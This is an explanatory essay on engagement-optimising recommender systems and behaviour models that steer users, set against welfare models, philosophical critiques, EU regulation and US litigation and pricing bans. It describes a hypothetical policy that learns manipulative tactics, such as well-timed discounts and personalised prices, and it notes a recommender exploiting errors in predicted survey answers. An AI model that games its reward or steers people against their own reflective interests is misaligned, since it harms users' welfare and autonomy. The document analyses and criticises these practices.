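
The company can raise the average session from five items to nine by making the feed either more worthwhile or more compulsive. The first change raises Dana's welfare by 80% and the second cuts it by 80%, but the average session is the same length in both cases.

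Even a complete list of session lengths may not show Dana's welfare. In this model, swapping p and q leaves the distribution of session lengths unchanged, because a session's length doesn't show how much of it each self was responsible for. Dana watches eight items on average whether q = 0.8 and p = 0.75 or q = 0.75 and p = 0.8, but her welfare is 2 in the first case and 0 in the second. A behaviour model that forecast session lengths perfectly would make the same forecasts for both feeds.

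Items that are more compulsive aren't always worse for Dana. If raising p from 0 to 0.5 also raises v from 2 to 2.4, because catchy items tend to be more enjoyable, her welfare on the original feed rises from 5 to 6. Engagement can also be a poor guide to welfare when there is no impulsive self. Suppose Dana wants to fix a tap. A guide that takes two videos, each worth 10 to her, gives her a welfare of 18. One that takes ten videos, each worth 2, gives her a welfare of 10 but produces five times as much viewing.

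A company can learn more by measuring more than session length. If sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, the feed may have become more compulsive. If many people leave as soon as the app suggests a break, they may have stayed only because nothing had interrupted them. Satisfaction surveys also help, because in the model, if p is larger than q, satisfaction falls as sessions get longer, at least beyond a certain length. All these methods require an assumption about psychology, such as what a break does to people.

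The model treats the reflective self's preferences as Dana's real ones. That fits the evidence that people use their phones more than they would like, but reflective plans can be too strict. Someone who resolves never to watch television and then enjoys an evening of it may have learned something about what they like. The model also assumes that users' tastes are fixed, so it leaves out habits and changes in preferences.

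### Power over everyone at once

The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar write about "automated influence", which means using AI to gather and analyse people's data and then target them with content meant to change what they do. Steering with a behaviour model is an example. Benn and Lazar argue that counting harms to individuals misses much of what is wrong with automated influence.

They think many individual complaints are weaker than critics suppose, because targeted adverts rarely change anyone's mind about anything important and one person's data are almost worthless. They compare users to millions of people who each own a piece of a priceless jigsaw, with many duplicates of every piece. A collector who buys a full set and assembles it hasn't obviously cheated any single seller. But the sellers together supplied the whole picture, and the collector alone now decides what to do with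 it. During the covid pandemic, for example, governments could use the technology companies' data on people's movements and contacts only on the companies' terms.

Individual consent does little to solve this. Suppose a fifth of users let a company train on their data, and the resulting model can infer sensitive facts about everyone else from details they can't avoid revealing, such as which device they use. A user who refuses then gains almost nothing. The only real alternative is to stay offline, which isn't reasonable for most people.

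Benn and Lazar also describe "stochastic manipulation", in which a company has only a small chance of changing any one person's behaviour but can predictably shift a large group's behaviour. They are most troubled that a few people can choose which way to push millions of others. *Political Philosophy of Data and AI* (2022) adds that familiar ideas about legitimate authority concern states and their officials, and don't easily fit companies that nobody voted for.

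This argument is easier to reconcile with the small effects in the experiments than a claim of mind control would be. It still requires the effects on groups to be real, and Benn and Lazar are more confident that automated influence contributed to recent political upheaval than the later experiments with feeds justify. Their fallback argument is that people who believe others are being manipulated may stop taking them seriously, much as they would if some of their neighbours might be robots that an opponent could reprogram. Only the companies can check how justified the suspicion is. But if the belief itself is harmful, critics who exaggerate the power of algorithms contribute to the harm.

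*Automated Influence and Value Collapse* likewise rejects the claim that users have little control over such influence, partly because targeted adverts are less effective than people think. It explains the harm through what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value collapse, in which a person comes to care about a narrower range of things.

Shoshana Zuboff makes the much stronger claim that competition pushes companies from watching people to shaping their behaviour. In her account of "surveillance capitalism", companies collect more data about people's behaviour than they need to run their services, and use the surplus to make predictions that they sell to other businesses. Buyers want reliable predictions, and companies can predict behaviour most reliably by causing it. She calls this power to shape behaviour "instrumentarian power". It works through devices instead of violence, and it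 doesn't require people to believe anything, as long as they do what is profitable. One of her examples is the game Pokémon Go, where businesses paid to have players sent to their premises.

Work on performative prediction supports Zuboff's account of why companies have an incentive to steer people, but her evidence of how far they succeed is weaker. Getting a player to walk to a particular café is much easier than changing how that player lives, and Benn and Lazar think it is an exaggeration to say we are all under "remote control". Zuboff has warned that we could lose our humanity to this kind of capitalism, as we may lose the Earth to industry. The experiments so far don't come close to showing this, but none tested a system that had spent years learning to steer the same people.

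### Something has to come first

The best-known version of the defence that companies can't avoid influencing people comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In their example, the manager of a school cafeteria has to put some food at the front. She could arrange the food to benefit the pupils, to maximise profit, to reward suppliers who bribe her, or at random. She might try to give the pupils what they would choose on their own, but their choices depend partly on where she puts the food. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that it makes no sense to object to influence as such.

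Even a feed that shows the newest posts first isn't free of influence. It exposed Facebook and Instagram users to more untrustworthy content.

This argument is a poor defence of any particular choice, as it was for the passenger on the crowded train. Thaler and Sunstein defend only arrangements that make people better off by their own standards and are easy to opt out of. A feed that keeps Dana watching when she would rather sleep, and hides the setting that turns this off, fails both tests. The argument also doesn't address Benn and Lazar's worry about power. A cafeteria manager's mistakes might affect 300 pupils, while a single company may choose the order in which a billion people see their options.

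### Leaving, and asking for help

In the two-selves model, people leave a service only when using it becomes worse than doing something else. Until then, the company can keep making the feed more compulsive, even though nobody has to use it. At the point of highest engagement in the table, Dana gains nothing from visiting.

Better alternatives help her. If W rises from 1 to 1.5, perhaps because a good rival has appeared, the highest p she will tolerate on the original feed falls from 0.83 to 0.625, and her longest average session from 10 items to about 6.7. But a company that maximises engagement will still leave her no better off than she would be elsewhere. Leaving may also mean losing touch with friends, and it does not reduce the company's power over the people who stay.

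A more hopeful reply is that the same behaviour models could help people keep their resolutions. A model that can predict when Dana will struggle to stop watching could be used to turn off autoplay at that moment, if she has asked for this. Suppose this cuts p from 0.8 to 0.5 on the original feed. Her average session falls from nine items to six, and her welfare rises from 1 to 4. On Frankfurt's account her autonomy improves too, because she now acts on the desire she endorses. Wall adds that people run their own lives partly by making binding commitments, though he thinks there should be limits on how far they can bind themselves.

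The log can't show what Dana has resolved to do. If she starts watching late again in March, she may have relapsed or changed her mind, and the recorded events would look the same. An independent tool, such as a browser extension that re-ranks her feed, would have the same problem if it learned only from her clicks. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* points out that such a tool would end up promoting whatever engaged her most. Dana would have to tell the tool what she wanted, and be able to change her instructions after a night's sleep.

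She would also need someone willing to provide the tool. By the model's figures, a video service that helped her would lose a third of her viewing. And if one trusted company managed everyone's resolutions, it would know when each user was weakest, and a less scrupulous owner would want to buy that knowledge.

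## What design rules and laws restrict

Suppose that a company called Marlow owns an online shop and a video service. The shop sells only Marlow's own stock. Anyone can upload to the video service, which has 50 million monthly users in the European Union (EU). Marlow pools the two sets of logs, trains a behaviour model on them, and uses it to train a policy whose reward is spending plus watch time. Dana, who in this example lives in Dublin, uses both services. The policy has settled on four tactics:

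- The feed starts with the videos that Dana will watch longest, and autoplay starts the next one.
- On Thursdays the feed includes films about winter walks, because people like Dana then tend to buy boots at the weekend.
- At 23:40, when Dana is tired, the shop sends a discount code that really does expire at midnight.
- The shop charges Dana €95 for boots that cost most people €85, because the model predicts that she will pay it.

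None of these tactics involves a false statement. Marlow could redesign the system voluntarily, or a law could force it to.

### Redesigning the system

The most direct change is to the reward. Marlow could ask a sample of viewers the next day whether a video was worth their time, then train a model to predict everyone else's answers. Suppose people watch a cliffhanger series for 40 minutes and 30% of them call it worthwhile, while they watch a film about mending boots for 25 minutes and 80% approve. Ranked by watch time, the series comes first. If Marlow multiplies the minutes by the share who approve, the film scores 20 and the series 12, so the film comes first. Marlow may lose 15 minutes of viewing each time it shows the film instead of the series. The shop could ask a similar question a month after each purchase.

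A policy can learn to exploit errors in predicted survey answers, as Kuaishou's policy did with errors in predicted views. People's stated wishes can also be partisan. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by users' own ratings, the ranking mostly left out tweets from the other political side.

Ranking for approval across groups addresses the second problem. X's Community Notes feature works roughly this way: it displays a user-written correction only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. In simplified form, the software fits the ratings of each item with

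approval = c + s × f.

Here f is a person's position on a scale that the software works out from past ratings, c is the item's general appeal, and s is how much approval depends on which side the person is on. The software ranks items by c. In this invented example, f is +1 for three-quarters of the audience and −1 for the rest:

| | Approval where f = +1 | Approval where f = −1 | Average approval | c | s |
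|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 90% | 30% | 75% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Video B | 65% | 61% | 64% | 0.63 | 0.02 |

A plain average favours A, and ranking by c favours B. Ranking by c could make Marlow's political videos calmer, but it would do nothing about the boots. It would also penalise good videos made for a minority, such as programmes in Irish.

In trials, such changes have reduced use by very different amounts. The alternative rankings that Stray and colleagues tested barely changed how long people spent on the platforms, and Marlow's managers could probably accept that without asking anyone. But a chronological feed greatly reduced time on Facebook and Instagram, and the daily limits that people set themselves in Allcott's study cut social media use by about 16%. Managers would need shareholders' support for a loss that large, which would also cost advertisers and video makers money.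 A penalty on preference shift, which cut engagement by about 30% in simulations, would be even harder to agree on. Marlow's managers would also worry that a rival would keep autoplay on and take their viewers, which is a reason to impose the same rule on every company.

User controls can fail even when they work as labelled. If Dana stops the video feed from using her shopping log, the policy may still show her the Thursday films, because her viewing alone suggests that she likes walking and the policy still earns reward when she buys boots. Marlow would have to drop spending from the feed's reward to remove that incentive. Defaults also matter, since most of the X users in Gauthier's study were on the default feed.

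A long-term comparison group would reduce Marlow's total watch time very little. If steering raises watch time by 1%, leaving out 1% of users lowers the total by only 0.01%. If Marlow left a random 1% of its EU video users out of all steering for several years, it could compare those 500,000 people with an equal number of steered users. By the 16/d² rule of thumb, it could detect a difference of about 0.006 SD. But Marlow would have to measure outcomes it might prefer not to know about, such as debt, returned goods and regret. The comparison would also miss changes that reach everybody, such as video makers producing whatever the policy promotes.

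Nobody could discover the purpose of the Thursday films by looking at Dana's screen. An outside auditor could train the policy twice on the same data, once with spending in the reward and once without, and see which videos moved up. The auditor would need the joined logs, the reward and a lot of computing power. Marlow would have to risk its trade secrets, and its users would have to accept another organisation handling their histories.

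### Pooling and manipulation under EU law

The pooling itself comes under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. A company must collect personal data for stated purposes, can't reuse it in incompatible ways, and needs a legal basis for each use, such as consent. Dana gave the shop her details to get boots delivered, and that purpose doesn't obviously cover choosing her films. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that Meta's interest in funding its network through personalised adverts didn't justify combining data from its own services and other websites without users' consent. Marlow would probably need consent too, and would have to offer an equivalent service to people who refused, possibly for a fee.

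Dana can also object at any time to profiling for direct marketing. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. If she did object, Marlow would have to stop using it to time her discount emails. The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone, but only if they have legal or similarly significant effects, and an extra €10 on a pair of boots almost certainly doesn't.

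The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The main ban has several conditions, which the midnight discount meets to different degrees:

| Condition | The midnight discount |
|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Arguable, because Dana can't see why the code arrived at 23:40 |
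| It aims to distort behaviour, or does so, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Arguable |
| People make a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have made | Yes, for some customers |
| This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Very unlikely for one pair of boots |

A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is at least reasonably likely. Tiredness isn't on the list, though severe poverty could count. The Act's introductory text says that harm can build up over time, so the ban might well apply if the policy learned to find compulsive shoppers and sent each of them 200 codes a year. Marlow would certainly cite the same text's statement that ordinary, lawful advertising isn't manipulative in itself.

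### The Digital Services Act and addictive design

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has rules for online platforms, which publish what their users upload. These rules cover Marlow's videos but not a shop that sells only its own stock. Platforms must explain the main factors behind their recommendations, and they can't use interfaces that deceive or manipulate people. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that this ban doesn't apply to practices already covered by the GDPR or by the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices.

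A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, like Marlow's, must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, pay for a yearly independent audit, assess and reduce "systemic risks", and give approved researchers access to data for studying those risks. With profiling off, Dana's feed would no longer depend on her predicted watch time. The researchers could ask for records of past experiments, but the Act doesn't clearly entitle them to make the platform run new experiments.

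The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, is now using the law's risk-reduction duty to act against addictive design. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary finding against TikTok. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's view that endless new videos can put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false". The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, or about $11 billion if TikTok's owner reached the $186 billion in sales it reportedly hoped for in 2025.

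In July the European Commission objected to the design of Facebook and Instagram, as Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) reports. Its objections covered infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026).

A second finding against TikTok, on 6 November, is more relevant to behaviour models because it concerns what the recommender chooses. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission objects to "rabbit holes", where the more videos about sadness or body image someone watches, the more of them the feed supplies. Marlow's policy would produce the same pattern if it learned that unhappy people watch sad videos for longer.

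All three findings are preliminary, so they don't yet establish that any of these designs is illegal. The companies can respond or offer changes before the Commission makes a final decision.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act (DFA), which would replace the directive on unfair commercial practices. *Digital Fairness Act* (European Commission, 2026) says the directive predates the "data and attention economy". The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions. The new rules would apply 12 months after the act came into force. The DFA and the KIDS Act, a September proposal to protect children online, are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo,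 2026).

The DFA would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces to every trader with an online interface, including Marlow's shop. It would also ban ten practices outright, such as fake notifications. As Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, the proposal confirms that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision". Consumer law could then cover a trick that kept Dana watching even if she bought nothing.

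For autoplay, endless scrolling and similar features, the proposal mostly requires an off switch. The Commission considered having them off by default, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, fears a repeat of cookie banners, where confusing settings frustrate people and their frustration becomes an argument for weakening the rules. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of the respondents who supported action on addictive design wanted such features to be off unless people opt in, though respondents chose to take part and don't represent the public.

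The proposal would help less with Dana's other complaints. It recognises that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable, but only if they are grave enough to impair the person's judgement. Tiredness at bedtime probably isn't grave enough. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the Commission's impact assessment favoured a general ban on personalised adverts that exploit vulnerabilities, but the proposed article on advertising doesn't contain one.

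The proposed rule on personalised prices would apply only if a price is reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders wouldn't have to process extra data to find out. This protects privacy, but it also benefits a system like Marlow's, which can learn to charge more to people with the habits of someone in distress even if the log has no column for distress. Dana's €95 price would stay legal in the EU, where online traders must already tell customers when automated decision-making has personalised a price.

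### American trials over addictive design

In the United States, courts have dealt with addictive design mainly through claims about harm to young people. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman's health by designing their services to be addictive, and awarded $6 million. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) quotes a campaigner who linked the verdict to one in New Mexico the day before. In June the judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies appealed in July, according to 630 KHOW's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

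Other cases have ended in settlements. In August Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures, which ended another trial and settled the claims of 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Reuters' *Meta, Snap Face Major US Legal Test* (2026) reports that in late October a case against Meta and Snap became the second with individual plaintiffs to go to trial. Meta settled with the teenage plaintiff within days, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026).

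After these outcomes, Marlow knows that autoplay for teenagers could be expensive, but it still has no rule to follow. A jury's verdict decides a particular case, and a settlement leaves the legal question open. A ruling on the Los Angeles appeals could set a precedent, but even then an adult like Dana who had only bought too many boots would have a much weaker claim than a child whose health had suffered.

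### Prices set from personal data

American states and cities have gone further than the EU in restricting personalised pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) lists bans in New Jersey, Connecticut, Maryland and Seattle. The bans differ in scope. New Jersey's law, signed in July, applies to groceries and covers online data and data from cameras and sensors in shops, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026). New York State's legislature passed a bill in June, but the governor had not signed it by mid-November.

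New York City's council passed its own bill on 12 November, by 44 votes to 5. *New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill* (2026) reports that the bill was awaiting the mayor's signature on 14 November and would take effect a year after becoming law. With some exceptions, it would bar businesses from using an algorithm and personal data to charge customers different prices for the same thing. If Dana lived in the city, Marlow couldn't charge her extra for the boots, even if it told her first. Marlow could still run a loyalty scheme based on past purchases, if members opted in and it didn't combine those purchases with other personal data, such as what they watched. Customers could also ask which data had affected a price.

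The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation. If Marlow overcharged 10,000 New Yorkers by $10 each, it would gain $100,000. It would risk up to $10 million in penalties if each sale counted as a violation.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer regulator, relies on disclosure instead. It said in a draft policy in August that Congress hasn't given it the power to ban personalised pricing in all circumstances. Under the draft, a business should disclose that it personalised a price, and which data it used, if customers would reasonably expect everyone to pay the same. The FTC takes no position on whether a fully disclosed price can still be unfair. There was no sign of a final version by mid-November.

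Nobody outside the companies knows how common the practice is. New York's council cited an investigation which found that prices in a grocery delivery platform's experiments differed by up to 23% between individuals. Smalley cautions that public evidence is limited. In October the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber and Walmart, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay.

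### What Marlow could still do

Even if all these proposals became law, Marlow could probably keep showing the Thursday films. The films are honest and Dana enjoys them, and the law mostly restricts practices that deceive people, impair their decisions or seriously harm them. A consumer authority might argue that Marlow was hiding a commercial purpose, but it would first need to know that boot sales were part of the feed's reward. Marlow might then satisfy the authority with a notice saying "We recommend videos partly because they lead to purchases", without having to stop showing the films.

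The law also tends to miss harms that are small for each person. The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the DFA's measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. That is about €30 for each of roughly 450 million people, and few would go to court over so little. The AI Act's ban mentions harm to groups, but it's unclear whether a regulator could add up millions of trivial losses and call the total significant. Fines based on a company's turnover suit this kind of harm better than individual lawsuits, because no single victim has to prove much.

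There is a third gap if Marlow sells its predictions. Suppose it scores every customer on how likely they are to buy late at night, and sells the scores to a travel site. Marlow keeps the logs and the travel site sends the emails, so neither has all the evidence of what happened to Dana. Both need a legal basis under the GDPR for sharing her data. But the AI Act's ban is hard to apply to a score that someone could also use to avoid bothering people at night, and New York City's bill is aimed at businesses that charge the prices.

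The law does apply to the seller in credit scoring. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a company that produces a credit score is making an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. That reasoning depends on the serious effect of refusing someone a loan, so it probably wouldn't extend to a holiday advert. A ban on selling the underlying data would be simpler, but California's governor called a "categorical ban" "a step too far" and vetoed one for location, biometric and other sensitive data, according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*.

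### Objections to stricter rules

Personalisation also helps people, and a broad rule could take that help away. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told the FTC that many retailers personalise prices to give some customers discounts. Whether a ban on this would hurt poorer customers depends on the market. Suppose that boots cost Marlow €40, careful shoppers will pay up to €70 and everyone else will pay up to €100. Marlow would like to charge each group its maximum. If it must charge 100 shoppers the same price, it will choose the more profitable one:

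| Careful shoppers out of 100 | Profit at €70 | Profit at €100 | Effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | €3,000 | €1,800 | The other 30 each save €30 |
| 30 | €3,000 | €4,200 | The 30 careful shoppers go without boots |

New York City's exceptions for loyalty schemes and for student or veteran discounts would help some of the careful shoppers in the second row, but not those who belong to no scheme and are not students or veterans.

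A ban on all steering would do more harm than a ban on personalised pricing. The reminders that helped New York students renew their financial aid were a form of steering. If only a limited number could be sent, choosing recipients by their predicted responses would have made the reminders more effective. A rule against using predictions of people's behaviour to influence them would ban those targeted reminders as well as the midnight discount.

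Vague definitions are a more practical worry. Marlow's lawyers can check whether a notification is fake, but they can't look up how many episodes make a series "addictive" or when a well-timed offer becomes "manipulative". Domínguez de Olazábal, who wants stricter rules, also finds it unclear whether a feature with an off switch could still break the DFA's general ban on manipulation. The Commission could add to the DFA's blacklist without new legislation. Sibony and colleagues welcome this as a way to keep up with new manipulative practices, but a company could spend a year redesigning its service and then find the new design on the list. Large companies can afford another redesign more easily than small ones.

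Critics can also point out that most experiments on feeds found small effects, while strict rules have definite drawbacks. This is a good reason to start with cheap measures that produce evidence, such as comparison groups and access for auditors. It's a weaker objection to narrow rules about what goes into a system. An inspector could enforce "don't use viewing history to set prices" by examining the pricing system's inputs, without deciding whether Dana was manipulated. Marlow might get round such a rule by using other data that reveal much the same thing, so the inspector would also have to test whether prices still varied with what people watched.
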